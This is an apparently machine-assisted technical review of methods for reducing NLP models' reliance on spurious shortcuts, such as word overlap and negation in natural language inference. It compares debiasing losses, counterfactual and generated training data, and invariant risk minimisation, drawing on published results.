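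Every method in the table beats ERM on HANS by 4 to 8 points, but single runs vary by about as much. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on the HANS word-overlap pairs where the right answer is "non-entailment", it ranged from 5% to 55%. Those pairs make up one sixth of HANS, so chance in this category alone can move the total score by 8 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on these 100 models, which found that those that did well on word overlap and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss, divided by a region of higher loss. ERM thus has at least two kinds of solution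 that are equally good on MNLI, and which one a run reaches depends on chance.

Averages over several runs are more reliable, and given the standard deviations in the table, a gain of 4 points is too large to be due to chance. The order of the methods is less certain, since product of experts scored 66.3%, 67.9% and 69.2% in the three studies. Learned-mixin, which did best on the artificial tokens, scored only 64.0% and 64.9% on HANS. Tuning adds further uncertainty because HANS has no validation set, so anyone who tunes a method for it has to use the test examples. When Mahabadi and colleagues did so, debiased focal loss rose to 72.0% on HANS and fell to 82.8% on MNLI.

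He et al. report separate F1 scores for each kind of HANS sentence. F1 combines recall (the share of a class's examples that the model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions for that class that are right). A model that always answers "non-entailment" gets an F1 of 67 for non-entailment and 0 for entailment. With a hand-built bias-only model, BERT's non-entailment F1 rose from 8 to 71 when the hypothesis reused words from the premise, from 0.4 to 41 when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 12 to 61 when it was a grammatical part of the premise. Entailment F1 also rose by 5 to 10 points, so the model hadn't simply switched to answering "non-entailment".

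Based on figures from Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss beats ERM on a mix of HANS and MNLI pairs once roughly 7% of the pairs come from HANS. Based on figures from Clark and colleagues, the threshold for product of experts is 19%. Pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise make up 0.6% of the MNLI training set.

Discounting the shortcuts in the hypothesis brings smaller gains. The usual test is the "hard" part of SNLI or MNLI, which contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On hard SNLI, Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2% with product of experts and to 83.0% with debiased focal loss. Accuracy on the whole SNLI test set fell by 0.4 and 1.0 points, respectively. On the hard part of MNLI's mismatched test set, product of experts gained 1.1 points with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

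### Avoiding the loss on ordinary data

An example that the shortcut labels correctly may contain much else to learn, and a model that hardly learns from the example misses that too. Utama and colleagues found that most of product of experts' drop in MNLI accuracy came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the MNLI accuracy but brought back the poor HANS score.

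Their alternative, confidence regularisation, trains on every example at full weight but with less certain targets. First they train a "teacher" model by ERM. Let *t<sub>k</sub>* be its probability for label *k*. The main model then learns to reproduce the softened probabilities

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.05, the main model's target for that label is 0.89, almost unchanged. If the bias-only model gives it 0.8, the target drops to 0.47. The correct label is still the most likely one, so the main model learns the right answer from the example without learning to base high confidence on the shortcut.

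As the table shows, this gained 8 points on HANS and lost nothing on MNLI. Some of the gain does not depend on knowing the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, without any bias-only model, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%.

Confidence regularisation did less well on a task where the shortcut is more common. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and almost 80% of its training examples can be solved from word overlap alone. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most of the softened targets were close to uniform. PAWS is a challenge set for this task, with question pairs that use nearly the same words. On its non-duplicates, accuracy was 9.8% for ERM, 19.8% for confidence regularisation and 49.9% for product of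 experts. On its duplicates the order reversed, with 96.9%, 91.0% and 71.0% respectively, so none of the three methods was accurate on both.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) makes a second proposal, to weaken the discount gradually during training. The researchers tested this with a bias-only model that was not designed for a particular shortcut. With product of experts, it recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. When they reduced the discount to zero by the end of training on the Quora questions, accuracy on PAWS fell back to the ERM level, so a model can still pick up the shortcut late in training.

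The drop in accuracy also depends on the bias-only model and on the network. Of the three bias-only models He et al. compared, the one that reads only the hypothesis gets 52.5% of MNLI right, and discounting it lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.2 points. The hand-built one gets 65.4% right, and discounting it lowered BERT's accuracy by 2.8 points. Discounting the same two models lowered the accuracy of ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, by 3.1 and 9.2 points.

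### Shortcuts that the task needs

All these methods assume that a model can do the task without the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, like "horror" in the film reviews. Others, like "not" in "The dog is not asleep", are necessary but not sufficient. Deleting "not" will usually change the label, but the label also depends on the premise.

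A model should ideally ignore an irrelevant feature, but one that ignored "not" would be useless for inference. He and colleagues similarly argue that the problem is the relation between such a feature and the label, not the feature itself. Methods that try to erase the feature can therefore do harm. Mahabadi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier method that trains a network to remove information that reveals the label from its representation of the hypothesis. On an older network called InferSent, the earlier method lowered accuracy on hard SNLI from 68.9% to 66.3%, whereas product of experts raised it to 73.7%.

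Product of experts leaves the feature in the input and changes only how much the model learns from each example. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that this kind of training makes the shortcut easier to extract from a model's internal representations. This isn't necessarily a problem for negation, since the model has to register a "not" to interpret it. It is more worrying for an irrelevant feature, because further training could make the model rely on that feature again.

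Necessary features also make the independence assumption behind the product less plausible. In a contradiction, a "not" in the hypothesis makes a "not" in the premise less likely, so the shortcut and the rest of the input are related even when the label is known. A bias-only model may also capture part of the real task. He et al. tried one that sees the words of both sentences but not their order. Words carry much of the meaning, and this model gets 66.1% of MNLI right. Discounting it lowered BERT's accuracy by only 2.4 points, but the accuracy of an older network that also ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because there was little else for it to learn.

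### Editing the training data

Ordinary training should not pick up a correlation that the training data no longer contain. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit IMDb film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. For SNLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis. When they revised the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with two different labels, so the hypothesis alone could not predict the label. A network given only the hypothesis classified 69% of the SNLI test set correctly when trained on SNLI, but only 44% after retraining on the original and revised pairs.

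The table shows accuracy on SNLI for models that see both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

A model trained on the edited set scores 11.7 points higher on revised pairs and 4.3 points lower on original pairs than one trained on the same amount of original data. It also scores higher on revised pairs than a model trained on half a million original pairs. However, the revised test favours the edited set, because the same editing process produced the revised pairs used for training and testing.

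Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why the benefit may not extend further. In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average value of *yμ*, so it indicates the label. An edit changes the label to −*y*, but any feature that the worker leaves unchanged still averages *yμ*, which now indicates the wrong label. Across the original and its edited copy, that feature no longer predicts the label. This is the desired result for a shortcut, but it also happens to every core feature that the worker leaves unchanged.

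A worker can make the review "a gripping plot and wonderful acting" negative by changing "gripping" to "tedious" and leaving "wonderful acting" in place. A model trained on the pair learns that "gripping" and "tedious" matter, and that "wonderful" is as uninformative as "horror". Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen existing shortcuts. If workers often turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", for example, the edited data will link negation to contradiction even more closely. One response is to allow larger changes. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser, more varied counterfactual reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, and in some settings these gave better sentiment classifiers than the hand-edited ones.

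### Generating and filtering data

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, wrote new training sets by machine. They first trained the language model GPT-2 to produce premises, labels and hypotheses in the style of SNLI or MNLI. A stronger classifier, RoBERTa-large, then removed pairs whose label looked doubtful. Finally, they rejected pairs that would strengthen a known shortcut, measured by

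$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

where *n* is the number of examples with feature *x* and *p̂*(*l* | *x*) is the share of them with label *l*. The statistic counts how many standard deviations that share lies above one third. For the 2,419 fully overlapping pairs in MNLI, 89% of them entailments, *z* is about 58. The features included single words, word pairs, sentence length, overlap and the answers of a hypothesis-only model. GPT-2 had picked up the shortcuts so thoroughly that this filter would have removed about 85% of its SNLI-style pairs, and Wu and colleagues had to train it further to avoid them.

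A BERT model trained on the filtered MNLI and the new pairs scored 67.7 ± 3.5% on HANS, compared with 54.4 ± 2.6% for ERM on the original data, and lost 0.7 points on MNLI. Training on all the original pairs and only the filtered new ones raised accuracy less on HANS, to 62.6 ± 5.9%, but increased it by 1.0 point on MNLI. The 13-point gain on HANS looks larger than those of the bias-only methods mainly because the ERM baseline is 7 or 8 points lower than in the experiments on those methods. Some of the gain may also come from RoBERTa-large, which is stronger at inference than BERT and helped choose the data.

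RoBERTa-large trained by ERM on the original MNLI scores 75.7% on HANS, higher than BERT with any of the methods above. Adding the new pairs also helped less with better pretraining, improving HANS accuracy by 8.2 points for BERT, 5.0 for RoBERTa-base and 2.9 for RoBERTa-large.

Deleting examples takes less work than writing them but is much cruder. He et al. removed every MNLI pair that the hand-built bias-only model got right and trained BERT on the rest. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On the word-overlap part of HANS, BERT scored an F1 of 66 for non-entailment and 10 for entailment, so it had learned the reverse of the shortcut.

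Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared a subtler filter with other ways of changing the data. The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on small parts of the data and removes the examples that they find easy, so nobody has to name the shortcut. They kept 10% of SNLI, trained RoBERTa on it and tested the result on ten sets of examples outside SNLI. Filtering had the best average, 65.8% against 61.7% for ERM. Three of the ten sets come from HANS, and separating them from the other seven gives a different picture:

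| Training | SNLI | HANS (mean of 3 sets) | Other tests (mean of 7 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on SNLI | 89.6% | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| SNLI and MNLI together | 87.8% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| SNLI with randomly altered copies | 87.2% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| Learned-mixin with a penalty against ignoring the bias-only model | 81.8% | 51.2% | 68.6% |
| Filtered SNLI | 62.6% | 59.6% | 68.4% |

The whole advantage of filtering comes from HANS. On the other seven sets, no method differs from ERM by more than 0.3 points. Filtering lowers the SNLI score by 27 points, and learned-mixin lowers it by almost 8. Filtering also hurt performance on other tasks. On six unfamiliar question-answering datasets, it reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9% to 21.4%, while training on several datasets at once raised it to 42.7%.

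### Tests built around something else

Discounting one shortcut may not help with another, even within the same dataset. When Mahabadi and colleagues used product of experts to discount the hypothesis-only shortcuts in MNLI, the model scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below ERM's 61.9%. Discounting word overlap instead added only 0.4 points on the hard part of MNLI. With bias-only models for both shortcuts, product of experts gained 1.1 points on hard MNLI and 6.2 on HANS, so the two corrections can be combined if the developer knows about both shortcuts.

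He and colleagues got a very different result from a similar experiment. Their hypothesis-only version raised BERT's F1 on non-entailments with word overlap from 8 to 80, more than the version built for overlap did. Neither team reports how much these scores vary between runs, and McCoy and colleagues saw accuracies from 5% to 55% in this category. Chance is unlikely to explain all of a rise to 80, but He and colleagues also trained the discounted model for eight passes through the data and the ERM model for four, which may have contributed.

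He and colleagues then tested the same shortcuts differently, by adding "false is not true" to ordinary MNLI pairs to introduce a negation, or "true is true" to reduce the word overlap. Under ERM, BERT almost stopped recognising entailments, with an F1 of 2 after the added negation and 19 after the reduced overlap. Discounting the hand-built bias-only model, whose inputs include both negation and overlap, had greatly changed the HANS scores, but here it gave F1 scores of 4 and 15. The researchers suggest that the added phrases also disturb the model in other ways, which correcting for a shortcut would not fix.

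Training on data that Wu and colleagues generated worked better across several kinds of test. BERT's average on a suite of seven tests rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, with individual gains ranging from 0.1 to 13.4 points. Their filter covered many more shortcuts than a single bias-only model does.

Existing NLI datasets from other sources come closer to a natural shift. Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI while discounting hypothesis-only shortcuts, then tested it on twelve other datasets, including SciTail, which draws on science questions, and several sets converted from other language tasks. Compared with ERM, debiased focal loss gained 1.0 point on average and product of experts 0.8. Both methods improved on all ten datasets other than the two versions of MNLI, which shares SNLI's shortcuts. On MNLI, the largest change was a loss of 0.8 points. These gains are small, and the comparison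 somewhat favours the new methods because Mahabadi and colleagues chose the strength of the discount, a setting ERM doesn't have, from seven values, in most cases using validation data from the target dataset.

Utama and colleagues ran a similar test without tuning for each target. They trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation against word overlap, which had beaten their ERM baseline by 7.6 points on HANS. The method gained 1.2 points on SICK, a set of simple sentence pairs, and 1.4 on SciTail, but lost 0.5 on RTE, an older inference benchmark, and 0.6 on a diagnostic set covering many linguistic phenomena. The average gain was 0.4 points. With a bias-only model that wasn't built for any particular shortcut, the same method gained on all four datasets, by 1.1 points on average.

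## Does training for invariance across environments beat plain training on text?

Most bias-only models capture a shortcut the developer already knows about. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies instead on differences in the shortcut's strength between training environments. On text, IRM has beaten ERM by up to 58 percentage points when researchers created a strong shortcut and reversed it in the test data. On the natural shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI, it gained one to three points, and on HANS it did worse than ERM.

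### From two levels to one penalty

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a label. If *R<sup>e</sup>* is the average loss in environment *e*, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

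The sum is ERM's objective with every environment weighted equally. The constraint allows only representations for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Checking this adds a second level of optimisation, with a separate minimisation for each environment.

Suppose that the word "horror" predicts the right label for 90% of one year's film reviews and 80% of the next year's. The best classifier that uses only this word should be 90% confident in the first year and 80% confident in the second. No single classifier is best in both years, so IRM's constraint excludes this representation. Suppose also that opinion words, such as "gripping" and "tedious", predict the right label 75% of the time in both years. A classifier that uses only these words and is 75% confident is best in both years, so they satisfy the constraint. ERM relies on "horror" instead because it is right more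 often. If "horror" were right 85% of the time in both years, it would satisfy the constraint too, so IRM needs environments where the shortcut's strength differs.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which *X*<sub>1</sub> causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*<sub>2</sub>. The noise in *X*<sub>1</sub> and *Y* has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of *Y* from both variables is 0.09*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.91*X*<sub>2</sub> in the first environment and 0.05*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.95*X*<sub>2</sub> in the second. The best prediction from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is *X*<sub>1</sub> in both. ERM therefore puts nearly all its weight on *X*<sub>2</sub>, and its error can grow without limit if something disturbs *X*<sub>2</sub> in a later environment. Using the environments as groups in Group DRO would not help. Under some technical conditions, training for the worst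 environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimising any such average puts most of the weight on *X*<sub>2</sub> here.

Solving the inner minimisations during training is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They also fixed the classifier at the number 1 and let Φ produce the logits by itself, since Φ can absorb whatever rescaling *w* would have done. The result is IRMv1, the version that nearly everyone uses:

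$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment *e*. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there. λ sets the weight of the gradient penalty relative to the ordinary loss, and with λ = 0 IRMv1 is just ERM.

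The table applies the formula to three simple models of the film reviews, using the logistic loss.

| Model | Loss, both years added | Penalty before λ | Total at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "horror", 85% confident | 0.85 | 0.015 | 2.35 |
| Uses words of opinion, 75% confident | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Ignores the review, 50% confident | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The model that uses the words of opinion has the lowest total loss once λ passes about 20. The last model also has a penalty of zero, because rescaling logits of zero changes nothing. Its only disadvantage is a higher ordinary loss, so training with a large λ can produce this model.

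### From a toy task to HANS

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on increasingly realistic inference tasks. In the simplest, the premise is the letter "a" or "b", and it entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. A second letter in the hypothesis predicts the label correctly for 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, so the matching rule is right only 75% of the time, as in the film review example.

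They then moved to SNLI and BERT. In one experiment they put a marker for one of the three labels in front of each hypothesis, and the marker was correct for 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The most realistic experiments used the shortcuts already in the data. The table compares tests where the shortcut usually or always gives the right answer with tests where it never does. The MNLI figures are F1 scores averaged over two classes, and the others are accuracies.

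| Data and shortcut | ERM, shortcut right | IRM, shortcut right | ERM, shortcut wrong | IRM, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task, second letter | 85.3% | 75.4% | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI, added marker | 93.5% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, hypothesis alone | 97.4% | 91.4% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MNLI, word overlap | 96.7 | 95.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM works perfectly on the toy task, but its advantage over ERM shrinks to 4.3 points on SNLI with added markers. A BERT model that never saw markers in training scored 88.9% on the same reversed test. Training with the markers therefore lowered ERM's accuracy by almost 10 points, and IRM recovered less than half of that. ERM avoided complete failure because the sentences predict about 90% of SNLI labels and the markers only 80%, whereas in the toy task the shortcut was the better predictor.

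Dranker and colleagues needed a bias-only model to build the environments for the natural shortcuts. The model sorted the training pairs by whether the shortcut gave the right label, the wrong label or no clear answer. They then sampled pairs so that the shortcut was right in 70% of the clear cases in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM therefore required the same knowledge of the shortcut as product of experts does. IRM gained 2.5 points on the SNLI pairs where the shortcut fails, about as much as Mahabadi and colleagues gained with debiased focal loss on hard SNLI, a similar set of pairs. But debiased focal loss lost only 1.0 point on the whole SNLI test set, whereas IRM lost 6.0 points where the shortcut was right and 1.8 where there was no clear shortcut.

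These losses make it hard for IRM to beat ERM overall. On a mix of SNLI pairs with a clear shortcut, IRM beats ERM only if the shortcut is right for fewer than 29% of them. That is worse than chance, since a shortcut unrelated to the three labels would still be right for about a third of the pairs. At that rate, ERM and IRM would be almost level.

The gains are also uncertain. On the SNLI pairs where the shortcut fails, IRM's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, nearly as large as the gain. For word overlap in MNLI, the gain was 1.5 points and the standard deviation was 3.9. Annotators disagreed more about the SNLI pairs where the shortcut fails, so some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels rather than the shortcut.

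On HANS, the IRM model trained against word overlap did worse than ERM. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in HANS differs from the one in their environments. Their results for each class are consistent with this. IRM got better at recognising entailments with little word overlap, but slightly worse at recognising non-entailments with high overlap, which are what HANS tests. On the revised premises that Kaushik and colleagues collected, the IRM model trained against hypothesis shortcuts matched ERM.

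### Prevalence, strength and data size

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data one at a time, testing each model on examples where the shortcut is wrong. *Prevalence* is the share of examples that contain the shortcut, whether or not it gives the right label. In their main experiments, it was 82% for the hypothesis shortcut and 52% for word overlap. IRM improved as prevalence rose, probably because more examples showed that the shortcut was unstable.

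*Strength* is how often the shortcut is right when it is present. ERM got worse as strength increased. IRM stayed about the same with the added markers and declined more slowly than ERM with the natural shortcuts, at least in the runs that succeeded. The third property is the size of the training set. ERM beat IRM on both natural shortcuts when the set was small, and for word overlap IRM was ahead only with the largest set, about 245,000 examples.

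In the smaller experiments, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training data, so a developer could identify and discard them without OOD data. The other runs mostly beat ERM when the shortcut was common and strong. IRM's average therefore understates the accuracy a developer would get after discarding the failed runs.

### Much larger gains on reversed shortcuts

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report much better results for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Their three classification tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB plot summary describes a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts for each task in three ways.

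In the first case, the label determines the shortcut. For the book reviews, they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. In the second case, confounding, a hidden variable changes some labels and also influences which word they insert. The third case, selection bias, leaves the texts unchanged but keeps mostly typical examples, such as long romances and short thrillers. In the test data, they reversed every shortcut completely, so all the romances were short, for example.

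| How the shortcut arises | Task | In distribution, ERM | In distribution, IRM | Reversed, ERM | Reversed, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the label | Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| | Film plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
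| | Film plots | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| | Film plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM beats ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points on the reversed data in all nine settings, and loses to it by 2.2 to 11.7 points in distribution. A smaller change in the test data than in the SNLI experiment would also be enough to make IRM the better choice. If 80% of the in-distribution examples are typical, as in the training data, then with selection bias IRM would overtake ERM once the typical share of the test data fell below about 61% for book reviews and 69% for film plots.

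The confounding results are less secure than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing OOD accuracy across four values, several levels of label noise and two strengths of each shortcut. For confounding, ERM beat IRM at every value of λ in all 12 combinations of task and noise level, and it beat the best value by 1 to 3 points. ERM scored between 74% and 88% in these runs, so it probably relied little on the shortcut. For the other two kinds of shortcut, with 20% of the labels flipped, IRM beat ERM by a wide margin at all four values of λ, so the choice of λ can't explain those gains.

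IRM's advantage also depends on how much the shortcut's strength differs between the environments. When the strength was the same in both, IRM could not detect the shortcut and behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its OOD accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested two shortcuts with more natural content. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The model had to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, such as physician and nurse. The person's gender matched the majority in their profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. The model could infer gender from names and pronouns, though it didn't receive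 the gender label.

Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed data rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, and every pair improved. The gain was 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 points for dissimilar ones. ERM relies less on gender when the work itself is easy to tell apart, as with rappers and nurses. In the hardest case, attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

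The reversal is artificial, and Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels so that gender could compete with the words about work as a predictor. In a single run with six professions instead of two, ERM got 70.6% of the reversed examples right. About a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue, so ERM relies much less on gender when the professions are easy to distinguish.

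The other test, ActorCorr, replaces actors' names in film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, the name becomes Morgan Freeman if the review is positive or Adam Sandler if it is negative. This rule always holds in one training environment and fails 15% of the time in the other. Models are tested on unchanged reviews, reviews where the name fits the sentiment and reviews where it conflicts.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
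|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name conflicts with the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty makes the model much less sensitive to the names but leaves it 3.5 points behind ERM on the whole test. With a mild penalty, λ = 10, IRM scores 74.5%, and its 0.6-point lead over ERM is within the variation between runs. When a quarter of the training reviews received a name, IRM with the best penalties beat ERM by 1.1 points.

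IRM's lower accuracy on unchanged reviews fits what *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls over-invariance, where a strong penalty also makes a model neglect useful features that are stable. Giving up the inserted names is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. In *DivIL*'s simulation with several stable features of differing variability, IRMv1 learned some much less than others. On ActorCorr, the strong penalty also overcorrected. The model recognised positive reviews 5 points more often with Adam Sandler's name than without it, although that name had marked negative reviews in training.

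### Why the two studies disagree

Dranker and colleagues also used artificial environments and test examples where the shortcut is always wrong. These choices limit what either study can show about ordinary data, but they don't explain why IRM gained 4 points with added markers in one study and up to 58 with added words in the other.

A more likely reason is the difference in models. Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear layer on top, which has 768 weights for a two-class task. A frozen encoder can't learn new features for the task, so ERM is more likely to rely on an easy shortcut. ERM scored 79.2% on the reversed markers in SNLI but between 11.7% and 41.7% on reversed words that came from the label.

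The small trainable layer may also make the IRM penalty more effective. A large network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any environment, so rescaling its logits hardly changes the loss and the penalty almost disappears, whichever features the network uses. Group DRO has the same problem with networks that fit all their training data. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to fully trained models.

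Label noise also affects whether IRM beats ERM. In the search for λ, with words that came from the label, ERM reached 80.7% on reversed news articles with no labels flipped, while IRM with λ = 100 reached 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. Noise makes the article's content a worse guide to the training label, so the shortcut becomes relatively more useful. Noise isn't the only cause of ERM's poor results, since on the book reviews ERM scored 41.2% even without it, compared with 67.6% for IRM.

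### When theory favours IRM

Lopez-Paz, one of the four researchers who proposed IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". Lopez-Paz gives two reasons: a label carries too few bits of information to determine a stable rule, and IRM's objective is hard to optimise.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data each method needs. They first considered covariate shift, where the frequency of different inputs changes but the relation between the *whole* input and the label does not. The best prediction from the whole input is then already stable, so ERM and IRM both approach it. For a large but finite set of candidate models *H*, the numbers of examples that guarantee a good result are

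$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|H|}{\delta}$$

where *L* is the largest possible loss, ν the excess loss that the user will tolerate and δ the probability of failure. With a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, IRM's bound is only 4% higher.

If the label produces the shortcut or a hidden factor influences both, however, ERM keeps using the shortcut even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, and with enough suitable environments, IRM gets within about √ε of the right solution with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as much data, which fits Dranker and colleagues' finding that IRM needs large training sets.

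Ahuja and colleagues confirmed this pattern on coloured digits. When the digit always determined the label and colour was linked to the label only through selection, ERM and IRM did about equally well. With a confounded colour, IRM had an error rate of 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

This may help explain the small gains on SNLI and MNLI. If the meaning of the two sentences determines the label, a negation word adds no further information about it, and the shift is close to covariate shift. ERM should then match IRM, given enough data and a good enough model. BERT is still well short of that, since it scores 62.6% on the SNLI pairs where the shortcut fails. Flipping labels makes the data less like this case, which favours ERM.

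### Why IRM can keep the shortcut

Even where IRM could help, it may need more environments than are available. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification model with some stable features and *d* features whose relation to the label varies. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable solution only if there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, a predictor that uses the varying features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training loss than the stable solution, so IRM selects it.

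Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose "horror" predicts the label for 90% of reviews in one year and 80% in the next, while "sequel" does so for 80% and then 90%. If the two words are independent given the label, the number of them that point to the right label has the same distribution in both years. A representation that adds up the two signals therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, even though both correlations could vanish in the third year. Two environments can rule out one spurious correlation, but real text contains many more, and Dranker et al. and Grunenwald et al. each used two environments.

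For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that has a tiny IRM penalty and ignores the shortcuts on nearly all the training data. On data far enough from every training environment, it behaves like ERM, and if the shortcuts reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor. IRM avoided this outcome in the experiments with a frozen encoder, where the trained part was linear. But a low penalty on the training environments doesn't guarantee that a large network has stopped using the shortcut.

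IRMv1 has a further weakness because its penalty checks less than the original constraint. It checks only whether rescaling all the outputs would help, so errors in different directions can cancel out. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with two yes-or-no features. The core feature was wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The shortcut was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% of the time in the test environment. On the test, ERM had a squared loss of 0.28 and the full version of IRM had 0.18, but the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows had 0.38.

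Adding more training environments in which the shortcut was wrong less than 28% of the time did not change the result. All three predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed in confidence but had the same accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss.

A core feature can also look unstable if the balance of labels changes between environments. Suppose "tedious" appears in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones in every environment. If half the reviews in an environment are negative, 91% of those containing the word are negative, but if only a fifth are negative, the figure falls to 71%. Requiring one classifier to be best in both environments would therefore count against the word, even though it is a core feature. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by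 keeping the label proportions equal in all environments, and they warn that their results don't cover cases where the proportions change.

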